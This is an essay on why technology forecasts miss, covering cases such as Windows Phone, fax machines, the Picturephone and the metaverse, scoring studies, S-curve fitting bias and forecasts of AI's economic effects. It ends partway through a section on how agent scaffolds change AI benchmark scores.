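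The same forecast was too low for smartphones as a whole. IDC's growth rate implied that makers would ship about 920 million in 2015, including about 190 million Windows phones. They shipped 1,433 million smartphones, according to IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Shipments Surpass 1.4 Billion in 2015* (2016). IDC later put the Windows phone figure at 11.1 million, according to Display Daily. In December 2015 IDC still expected 31.3 million, and OnMSFT, a site that covers Microsoft, could not explain the difference. Even 31.3 million is only a sixth of the original forecast for Windows phones.

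The research firm Ovum was less optimistic than IDC, expecting Windows Phone to reach only third place, and not until 2016, according to Fox Business' *IDC*. When IDC repeated its forecast in June, Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011) doubted that many other analysts would agree.

The usual explanation for the failure of smaller smartphone platforms is that they lacked apps. *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2020) describes smaller American platforms, including Windows Mobile, as having "tipped out of the market", meaning that the loss of users drove away developers and the loss of apps drove away more users. In their analysis, some apps matter much more to users than others, so a platform with thousands of apps can still be in trouble if it lacks the few that most people want.

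Popular apps were released for the two leading platforms, the iPhone and Android. *Platform Choice by Mobile App Developers* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2014) found that their developers had strong reasons to supply both. A Windows version was harder to justify because it would reach few new customers. In 2015 Apple shipped about 21 iPhones for every Windows phone. Gartner said that year that Windows would remain small because consumers were attracted to "competing ecosystems".

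This evidence doesn't show how many more Windows phones people would have bought if the apps had been available, and Windows Phone had other problems. Nokia would not have a full range of Windows phones until 2012. *Smartphone Market To Grow* (Redmond Magazine, March 2011) quoted the technology journalist Larry Dignan's warning that customers who left Nokia in the meantime might not come back. Most Symbian users switched to Android, which also had cheaper phones. The lack of apps better explains why Windows Phone could not recover than why it had so few users to begin with.

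## Forecasts that were too high, and whether underestimation is the rule

In 1968 American electronics firms expected fax machines to sell the way office copiers had. Xerox and Magnavox already made them, and Litton, Stewart-Warner and others were entering the market. *MEGAMISTAKES* (Schnaars, 1989) mentions an executive who predicted sales of 500,000 machines within a few years, at a time when businesses were using only about 4,000 for correspondence. In 1987 sales were just approaching 300,000 a year.

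Schnaars blames the delay on machines that were slow and cost too much. The comparison with copiers also obscured the fact that a fax machine, unlike a copier, is useless without a compatible machine at the other end. Early machines from different makers often couldn't exchange pages. In 1980 the international standards body for telephony agreed on a digital format that let any maker's machine send a page in about a minute. The steep growth that Economides and Himmelberg studied came after both this standard and a large fall in price, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to incompatibility and how much to high prices.

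AT&T's Picturephone, a desk telephone with a small screen, fell far short of a forecast made for it. AT&T showed it at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. In 1969 the Institute for the Future, a research group working for AT&T, predicted that Americans would have 3 million of them by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion, or about $140 a month per phone. AT&T charged a similar price, $160 a month, when it launched the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, but it won only a few hundred subscribers.

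The Picturephone's forecasters had counted on several complements. They expected users to attach keyboards, work on distant mainframe computers, and look up stock prices and airline reservations. These services became common decades later, on the web. The Picturephone also had so few subscribers that a customer who signed up alone had almost nobody to call. A trial at the chemical company Union Carbide went well and reduced visits between offices, perhaps because the people who needed to see each other all had the equipment. People now often make video calls on phones and computers they bought for other reasons, although Schnaars had concluded that they didn't want to see each other on the telephone.

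Consumer virtual worlds are a more recent example. In February 2022, a few months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the "metaverse" for work, shopping, education or entertainment. Meta's main virtual world, Horizon Worlds, relied on its users to build places worth visiting. According to internal documents described by the Wall Street Journal in October 2022, it had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, and only 9% of the places they had built ever drew at least 50 visitors. This was the feedback loop of the earlier worked example in reverse, since a lack of visitors discourages users from building, which gives others less reason to visit.

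Gartner's definition of the metaverse was broad enough to include Roblox, where outsiders build games that run on ordinary phones and computers. Roblox had about 150 million daily users in late 2025. Even if all of them count as metaverse users, the forecast was more than ten times too high.

### What larger samples show

The people who collected these examples were looking for failures, just as Rosenberg was interested in successes when he collected his. Several researchers have tried to reduce this selection bias by scoring large numbers of forecasts.

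Schnaars, a marketing professor, reviewed dozens of corporate studies and business press articles. He classed only about 20% of the forecasts as successes, and most of the others missed by a wide margin. *MEGAMISTAKES* (1989), a Los Angeles Times review of his book, describes a 1966 forecast for which the engineering company TRW consulted 27 leading scientists. They expected a nuclear power plant on the moon by 1980 and newspapers printed on home fax machines by 1984. *Flawed Forecasts*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cites a 1972 prediction that moving pavements would be a $6 billion business for Goodyear in the 1980s.

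Magazines tend to print exciting forecasts, so 20% is probably lower than the success rate of forecasts that companies kept private. Schnaars also noticed that forecasters in the same period shared the same preoccupations, such as space travel and nuclear power in the 1960s and energy shortages in the 1970s. A hundred forecasts from one year are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

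In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the whole list, rather than chosen examples. The panel rated the list more favorably than Krugman had, but still judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

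Such ratings are weak evidence about underestimation. Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to happen, so any item that failed was a forecast that was too high. If they overlooked something important, the panel had no item to mark wrong.

Scoring can hide an underestimate even when a forecast includes a number. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, explain that assessors commonly call a forecast successful if adoption met or exceeded the predicted level. By that rule, the forecast of 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers was a success, although it was too low.

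Studies of timing can detect errors in both directions. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts that each gave a date for an event. It counted a forecast as successful if the error was within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. By this standard, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

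One of the same researchers later repeated the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, using long-term forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could check 435. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy and natural resources. About 35% of those checked succeeded, or 37% of those on technology, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion.

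Mullins also found that early and late errors were about equally common. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no drop in success at longer horizons. But all of these forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, and the scoring was more lenient for the longest ones, so a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

Comparing early and late errors leaves out many forecasts, because a forecast has a timing error only if the event eventually happens. In Mullins's statistical analysis, the event happened for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. A technology that never arrives is the extreme case of one that arrives late. Some of the other 187 forecasts were about population or economic growth, where a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster was too hopeful, but including the failures would almost certainly shift the balance towards forecasts that were too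 high.

The expert forecasts in the sample erred in both directions. Nearly all of them came from a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. Only 19 of the 58 predicted events happened, but those 19 came about six years earlier than expected on average. Some may only seem early because of how the researchers interpreted the forecasts. For example, one prediction was for a light rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, but armies had been using bazookas since 1942.

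Kott and Perconti reached a more favourable verdict. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020, made from 1990 to 2000, asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate them, and found that overall accuracy was high. Their test was whether anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. A technology could pass without becoming common, so the study shows that people can foresee what engineers will build but doesn't test whether they can foresee how much others will use it.

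Forecasts about computing did better than others in all these studies except Mullins's, which doesn't separate computing from other technology. Albright's panel rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, and no more than half in any other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and Kott and Perconti found the same for military technologies that gather or process information. Schnaars thought computing was the one industry in which boastful predictions kept coming true, because its products got steadily better and cheaper for decades.

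Most of the famous underestimates are about computers, phones and networks, so they are a poor guide to technology in general. In most other fields, the typical published forecast seems to have been too high.

### Why lists of famous failures mislead

People who collect failed predictions usually start with a technology that succeeded and look for someone who doubted it. This method would make even a perfect forecaster look foolish. Suppose that 100 technologies each have a 10% chance of being worth 100 and are otherwise worth nothing. The best single estimate for each is 10. If ten succeed, a collector who looks only at those will find ten forecasts that were too low by a factor of ten. Another collector can look only at the ninety failures and conclude that forecasters are far too optimistic.

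Some of the best-known quotations are also doubtful. Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saying in 1943 that the world market was about five computers. The story may come from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had hoped for five orders on a sales trip and had come back with eighteen. That was a real but small underestimate. According to Schnaars, the younger Watson said in 1968 that he saw no real limit to the computer industry's growth. The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones is just as hard to trace.

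Collections of over-optimistic forecasts have aged badly too. Schnaars made fun of a Cadillac concept car that had a rear-facing camera instead of a mirror and a screen that showed the car's position. He asked whether these were better than a mirror on a bracket and a paper map, which drivers were reluctant to buy even for 75 cents. His doubts were reasonable at 1989 prices, but he judged the screen on its own, and it became far more useful once drivers had satellite positioning, digital maps and live traffic reports. Since 2018 American regulators have required a rear camera in every new car.

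### Too high for most technologies, too low for all of them together

A forecaster can overestimate most technologies and still underestimate their total value, because a few successes are much larger than the rest. In the following invented example, a forecaster expects each of ten technologies to reach $2 billion in sales.

| Outcome | Number of technologies | Forecast for the group | Actual sales of the group |
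|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 4 | $8 billion | $0 |
| $0.5 billion each | 3 | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | 1 | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $60 billion | 1 | $2 billion | $60 billion |
| **All ten** | **10** | **$20 billion** | **$65.5 billion** |

Eight of the ten forecasts were too high, but their total was too low by a factor of more than three. Without the largest success, the forecast total would have been $18 billion and the actual total $5.5 billion, so the forecast would have been too high by about the same factor. A researcher who counts forecasts will therefore disagree with one who adds up dollars, whose answer depends on a single technology. Sales of the technologies that Funk studied were similarly uneven.

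This lopsidedness arises naturally if the causes of success multiply each other. Let the actual value of a technology be the forecast multiplied by four factors, one for each of the four sources of shortfall (improvement, price, complements and uses). Each factor is equally likely to be 2 or ½. There are sixteen equally likely combinations. In six of them the forecast is exactly right, in five it is too high and in five it is too low, so the forecaster has no tendency to err in either direction. But the average of each factor is 1.25, and the average value of a technology is

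1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 2.4 times the forecast.

Most of the excess comes from the rare cases in which several factors turn out well together, including the one in sixteen where the technology is worth sixteen times the forecast. In this example, complements account for no more of the error than any of the other three factors. Fye and colleagues found balanced errors in forecasts of dates. Even if errors in forecasts of value were balanced in the same way, forecasters could still greatly underestimate the combined value of all new technologies.

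A 20% success rate may be acceptable to an investor who can hold many small stakes, but a company that has to bet on one product would do better to heed Schnaars.

### Curves fitted too early

Low forecasts can also come from fitting curves to early data. In 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that standard models of how products spread give systematically wrong estimates from early data alone. Wagenvoort measures this error in detail in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026).

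The most common S-curve is the logistic,

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where *Q* is the number of users at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the growth rate and *t₀* is the year in which half the ceiling is reached. While *Q* is far below the ceiling, the curve is almost the same as the exponential

Q(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt).

Forecasters can estimate *k* from data in this phase, but they can't reliably separate *L* from *t₀*, because the two appear only in the combination L e^(−kt₀). The data therefore look nearly the same whether the technology will reach a low ceiling soon or a high ceiling later.

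Suppose the true ceiling is 10,000 users, the growth rate is 0.3 a year and the latest figure is 500 users. A curve with a ceiling of 4,000 and a midpoint about three years earlier gives 465 users for the same year. Five years before that, the two curves give 116 and 114. With errors of 10% in the data, nobody could reliably tell them apart. Twenty years after the latest figure, the first curve reaches about 9,550 and the second about 3,930.

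In principle, this confusion could produce estimates of the ceiling that are too high as often as too low. To test this, Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial histories with a known ceiling and fitted curves to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the true value, and three quarters of the estimates were below 55% of it. The typical forecast followed the true curve until adoption reached about 20% of the ceiling, then fell behind. The bias didn't disappear until the data extended to 30 to 40% of the ceiling.

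Wagenvoort got a different mix of errors with ordinary nonlinear least squares, a common fitting method whose assumption about noise was wrong for these histories. The median estimate was still too low, at about 70% of the true ceiling, but a quarter of the estimates were more than twenty times too high, so the average was much too high.

These simulations include no new complements and fix the ceiling from the start, yet the forecasts are still too low. If an analyst in the early 1990s fitted a curve to mobile phone subscriptions and got a low ceiling, the error might therefore have come from the fitting rather than from overlooking apps or even falling prices. New complements can make the underestimate worse by raising the real ceiling while the technology spreads, but a historian would need to remove the fitting bias before measuring their effect.

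Solar power shows that underestimation can have several causes. According to studies that Wagenvoort reviews, energy scenarios have often underestimated solar capacity by a factor of 10 to 20. Many of them came from large economic models rather than fitted curves, and some of those models limited how fast solar could grow or how cheap it could become. Nearly all the major ones assumed that a solar plant would cost about €1 per watt or more in 2050, although the average had already fallen slightly below that in 2019. Forecasters seem to have gone wrong mainly by not anticipating falling prices.

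Wagenvoort also proposes a correction, which simulates histories with the same growth and noise as the real data, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate to match. For solar, it gives more than 9,000 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. This projection is rough, because the solar data are about five times as noisy as the main simulations and the correction works less well with noisy data.

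Every simulated technology completes its S-curve, so the simulations leave out the products Schnaars wrote about. Firms often fit a curve to the first few sales of a new product, but most new products never sell much, and for those the fitted curve is far too high. The statistical bias can explain why forecasts are too low for technologies that eventually succeed, but it gives no reason to think forecasts are too low on average.

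### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Psychologists have another explanation that doesn't depend on technology. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, which holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that a more detailed description of the same event seems more likely. Each description has a level of support, *s*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

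P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

When one possibility is split into two separate ones, people usually give the two more support in total than they give the original. In one experiment by Tversky and Koehler, people estimated on average that 58% of American deaths were from natural causes. When asked instead for separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, people gave figures that added up to 73% on average. The true figure was above 90%.

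An earlier experiment more closely resembles the problem of missing complements. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". Some saw a list with several major causes removed. They should have moved the probability of those causes to the last category, raising it to nearly half, but they raised it only to about 14%.

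The possibility that somebody will invent a new use for a technology is a category of the same kind. A forecaster considering the laser in 1960 could list its existing uses, but had to put optical fibre, compact discs and eye surgery under "other". If people treat that category as these experiments suggest, they will give it too little weight even when they know it exists. A forecaster could compensate by asking how much of the value of older technologies came from uses that nobody had listed at the start.

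Support theory can also explain forecasts that were too high. The Picturephone's supporters had a detailed list of uses, from sales calls to stock prices, but had listed few of the ways it could fail. By the same reasoning, this detail would have made success seem more likely than it was. The direction of the error depends on whether people have described success or failure more fully. Neither experiment involved technology forecasts, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

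### The evidence for Amara's law

Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara led the Institute for the Future for most of the 1970s and 1980s. Shortly before he took over, the institute predicted 3 million Picturephones.

The fax machine fits the first half of the law, and the internet arguably fits both, if we combine the dot-com forecasts with Stoll's. But the law has no set length for either run, so a believer can always say that a disappointing technology is still in its short run. Even the Picturephone can now pass as an early version of the video call. The second half can come true only for technologies that eventually succeed, and Goodyear's moving pavements have not done so yet.

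A fair test would need forecasts for many technologies, chosen in advance, with both near and distant dates. Mullins's sample comes closest. If the law applied to dates, the shorter forecasts would tend to give dates that were too early and the longer ones dates that were too late. Mullins plotted the timing errors against the length of the forecasts and found no such pattern. But even the shortest forecasts in the sample were made ten years ahead, and the law is about the size of a technology's effect, not its timing.

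Wagenvoort presents the bias in fitted S-curves as a statistical basis for the law. The simulations support the law's second half, that people expect too little in the long run, for technologies that complete the curve. On the first half, that people expect too much in the short run, Wagenvoort argues that fitted growth rates come out too high and make near-term forecasts slightly too optimistic, but the simulations showed almost no bias in the growth rate. The first half therefore rests mainly on individual cases, such as the fax machine in 1968 and online trade between businesses in 2000.

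## Forecasts of AI's economic effects, with and without complementary software

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, three researchers connected with the company and one at the University of Pennsylvania estimated how much American work language models could affect. A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to text. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) made separate estimates for the model alone and for the model with software built on it. The first roughly describes a *bare model*, which takes a prompt and returns text without tools or a surrounding program. Comparing this standalone estimate with the second gives a measure of what standalone estimates leave out.

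Eloundou and colleagues used a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as setting up a ventilator or emailing a customer to confirm an order. They called a task directly exposed if using the model through ChatGPT or a similar page would at least halve the time a person takes to do it, with no loss of quality. They called it exposed through software if the model alone could not save that much time but a program built on it could. For example, GPT-4 has no access to the current time, but software can easily supply it.

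People who had reviewed language models' output for OpenAI rated most of the activities that make up the tasks, and the researchers rated the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately rated every task. The human ratings put the share of tasks exposed to the model alone at 15%, rising to 47% with added software. GPT-4's ratings put the shares at 14% and 56%.

The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* estimates that a language model with a simple interface could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. With current and likely future software, the share is just over 46%.

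Software therefore multiplies the number of exposed tasks by about three, but the number of heavily exposed jobs by about 25. The multiples differ because a job counts as heavily exposed only when its share of exposed tasks passes the cutoff at half. A job with 20 tasks does not count if the model alone speeds up three of them, but it does if software raises that number to eleven. The figure for tasks is a better guide to how much software adds.

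The total for the model alone is also more reliable than the list of tasks behind it. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time if each had picked about 15% of tasks at random. Their ratings matched much better when they included software.

Exposure doesn't measure whether anyone will build the software, what it will cost or when firms will use it. It also doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. The raters often disagreed about tasks, such as meetings, that could become faster only if several people changed their habits. The database also lists only tasks that people already do, so it leaves out any new work that AI creates, just as a similar list for a steam-powered factory would have included oiling the shafts but not designing a factory without them.

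Eloundou and colleagues also expected language models to help programmers write the software that makes the models more useful. A technology that makes its own complements cheaper could strengthen the feedback between users and developers, as cheaper apps did in the earlier worked example of a device.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used these ratings in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), where he estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year. The bank Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. The two forecasts used different measures of productivity, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

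Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there. If 10% of the economy becomes 20% cheaper to run, productivity rises by about 2%. His estimate uses four inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, weighted by wages |
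| Share of exposed work that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Experiments with office writers and customer-service staff |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53.5% | Industry statistics |

Multiplying them gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%. The experiments had tested fairly easy tasks with clear measures of success, but about 27% of the exposed work was harder, such as diagnosing a problem. Acemoglu assumed that AI would save about a quarter as much on this harder work, and called the assumption speculative.

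The forecast partly accounts for complementary software, because the 20% includes tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software. But its estimate of the saving per task comes from studies of early tools. Noy and Zhang found that people with access to ChatGPT-3.5 finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that a custom assistant made customer-service staff about 14% faster. Acemoglu averaged the two figures and applied the result to the next ten years, so the forecast does not account for later software that would save more time on each task.

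The second input may be the weakest because Svanberg and colleagues studied only tasks that involve images. Acemoglu admits that applying their result to all of AI is "not an innocuous step". If AI could profitably do all the exposed work, the same calculation would give a gain of 2.9%. If AI also reduced the labour cost of that work to zero, the gain would be about 11%. The method therefore limits how large a gain it can forecast, just as even free energy could have cut a steam-powered factory's costs by only a few percent.

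### What Acemoglu left out, and why

The ceiling exists because Acemoglu counts only savings on existing tasks. His forecast leaves out new tasks, new products, the reorganisation of production and any effect of AI on the pace of scientific discovery. He acknowledges that new tasks and products were important for electricity and the internet.

Acemoglu gives three reasons for omitting new tasks and products. The first is that they are hard to measure. The second is that AI companies were concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, so many useful new tasks were unlikely to appear quickly. The third is that larger benefits may require new institutions and regulations. Acemoglu thinks generative AI could bring "much bigger gains", but only if the industry changes direction, for example by building tools that give electricians or nurses reliable information. The MIT Shaping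 the Future of Work Initiative's *AI agents are not your coworkers* quotes a later comment in which Acemoglu still complained that companies were marketing AI agents as replacements for people.

Some new tasks may also do harm. Acemoglu used a study of social media to estimate, very roughly, that manipulative uses of AI and spending on computer attacks and defences could add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72%.

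*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many forecasters, including other academic economists, expect far larger effects than Acemoglu does. It reviews the four ways he says AI could raise productivity. His estimate includes only automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks.

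The iPhone's history is a reason to doubt Acemoglu's argument about the industry's priorities. Apple did not plan to let outsiders write programs for the phone, yet within two years those programs were a large part of its appeal. A platform maker's current work may be a poor guide to what others will build, although they can build only what the maker allows.

Acemoglu's omission of science is also open to challenge. He thought AI was unlikely to produce large-scale advances in science within ten years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and would greatly speed up biology and medicine. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that by September 2026 AI had solved open problems in mathematics but had not sped up drug discovery nearly as much. Acemoglu was too cautious about mathematics,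 but a new proof does not raise national productivity until somebody finds a use for it.

Acemoglu does consider complements. He cites an estimate that the gains from digital technology stay flat for at least 20 years while organisations adjust, and gives this as a reason why even his forecast of 0.66% may be too high. If he is right about the delay, the forecast could be accurate for 2034 and still far below AI's eventual effect.

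### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians may also fail to count complements while firms are building them. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) point out that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work, train people and write software. This spending is an investment because it pays off over several years, but much of what it creates never appears on a balance sheet.

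Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth 100 a year. For two years, ten of them build an online ordering system instead of making goods. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10%, although the work on the ordering system is also worth 10 a year. In the third year everybody returns to making goods, and the new system raises output to 110.

Statisticians now see the same workers and equipment producing 10 more than at the start, and attribute the whole increase to higher productivity. But the system cost 20 to build. If a normal return on that investment, including wear and tear, is 4 a year, the true productivity gain is only 6. Measured productivity was too low while the firm was investing and is too high afterwards, so a graph of the error over time is shaped like a J.

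The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Measured growth is too low while investment in these hidden assets is growing faster than the stock of them, and too high once investment slows. The error in growth disappears when both grow at the same rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no such error for research and development, where investment has been steady for decades, but a large one for software. The 2021 journal version of *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that counting the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

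Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred the value of firms' intangible assets from the stock market. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and machines are worth, the difference may reflect trained staff and better processes. It may also reflect market power or excessive optimism, in which case the estimate, and any correction based on it, would be too large.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought AI probably could not explain most of the slowdown in American growth after 2010. For AI to explain all of it, firms would have needed to spend between 2.7 and 4.1 times as much on hidden complements in 2017 as on AI directly. The researchers considered this ratio plausible, but firms had been spending much less on AI only a few years earlier.

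### Tests on firms

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual manufacturing businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on the use of AI in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Factories at the time used AI, for example, to inspect photographs of finished products for defects.

Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Using a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of AI, McElheran and colleagues estimated a loss of about 44%. They do not consider this typical, because it applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the necessary skills.

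Early adopters that survived grew faster later. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But this comparison leaves out firms that failed after adopting AI, so the later gains look more certain than they were for a firm deciding whether to adopt.

The early losses were at least partly real, not just the measurement error that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had described. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, and plants bought robots and cut jobs. In older plants, about half the loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. In the earlier formula, *y* fell before it rose, because adopting the new technology disrupted complements that the plant already had. A forecaster who counts only the complements that firms will gain could therefore be too optimistic about the first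 few years.

*The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports a similar curve for generative AI in American banks, but the evidence is weaker. The paper dates each bank's adoption from the first mention of generative AI in the bank's financial filings. As a share of assets, adopters' annual profit was about 0.10 percentage points lower than that of similar non-adopters in the quarter before the mention, and 0.30 points higher in the quarter of the mention. The paper interprets the dip as spending on preparation.

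Reorganisation normally takes years, so it does not easily explain such a sudden recovery. Banks may be more willing to announce AI projects when profits are improving. Profit is a poor measure of productivity, since interest rates and bad loans also affect it.

### Faster research and slower testing

A survey of scientists shows more directly how a slow complement can hold back the gains from AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined answers from more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million exchanges with Gemini, Google's AI system, and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

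The faster work created backlogs at later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 44% of the scientists told Google research economist Codreanu and colleagues that their main bottleneck had moved towards these stages over the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, according to Codreanu, whom Hall interviewed.

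These figures depend on scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A longer list of hypotheses is not necessarily progress, since AI can make weak ideas as easy to produce as good ones.

Records of how scientists use AI support the same conclusion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

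The later stages matter because AI that speeds up only part of the work has a limited effect on output. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with four for reading, analysis and writing and six for experiments. If AI halves those four months, the project takes eight months, and the laboratory can complete 25% more projects. Even if AI cut them to zero, the project would still take six months, and the laboratory could complete only 67% more.

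The same calculation shows why AI might lead somebody to invest in faster experiments. Before AI, halving the time for experiments would cut the project from ten months to seven, allowing 43% more projects. Once AI has halved the rest of the work, the same improvement cuts it from eight months to five, allowing 60% more. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, improving a general-purpose technology likewise raises the return on improving its complements.

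How quickly complements arrive also depends on whether they are software or physical equipment. Software can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, and AI makes such software cheaper to write. Researchers testing a prediction about a protein have to make the protein and try it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up medicine within ten years are therefore also predicting improvements in laboratories that better language models alone will not bring about.

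## How much an AI model's test score depends on its scaffold

Eloundou and colleagues had to guess how much added software would help a language model. For work that a computer can grade, researchers can measure this by running the same model in several surrounding programs, which engineers call *scaffolds* or harnesses, and comparing the scores. A scaffold gives the model context and tools, carries out its actions and determines when to stop. It is a complement of the model and may come from the model's developer, another company or a university.

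### One repair task, step by step

Many of the comparisons use SWE-bench Pro, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks) from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks come from real software projects. In each task, an *agent* (a model together with its scaffold) gets a description of a change and edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit works.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from vuls, a program that looks for security holes in computers. The agent has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. If vuls cannot read an application's name, it should use the folder's name without the ending, so Sample.app becomes "Sample".

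A run might start with the scaffold building the context, which is the text the model will receive. The context contains the description of the change, a list of tools and the format for requesting them. The project's code is usually too long to include, so the model returns a request, for example to search for the code that deals with Macs. The scaffold finds the request in the model's text, runs the search on an isolated copy of the project, and adds the result to the context for the next call.

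The model keeps nothing between calls, so it has only what the scaffold sends back. After thirty steps the record may be very long. The scaffold can send all of it, summarise the older part or retrieve only the passages that seem relevant. If the model tries to run a project's tests and the command fails, one scaffold may pass on the raw error message, while another retries the command in case the fault was temporary. Some scaffolds also have the model check its work before submitting it. The run ends when the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

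A *bare model* would get the description, perhaps with a few files pasted in, and would have to write the whole change in one reply. It could not search for the right file or find out whether its code runs. Nearly all tests of this kind of work therefore use a scaffold, so in practice testers choose between scaffolds, and even the general-purpose ones differ. The mini-swe-agent scaffold offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have that time limit.

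### Four ways a score can mislead

A test score can mislead people about a model in four ways. The level may be wrong. For example, a model that solves 46% of the tasks in a test might solve 55% of them in a product. The ranking may be wrong because a different scaffold would have put another model first. The trend over time may be wrong if scaffolds improve along with the models and people attribute all the gains to the models. The score may also be well below the best the model could achieve, which matters most in safety testing.

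Researchers can check the level and the ranking by running the same models under several existing scaffolds. The trend and the highest attainable ability are harder to check, because they also depend on scaffolds from other years, including ones that nobody has written yet.

### A gap of 9.5 points

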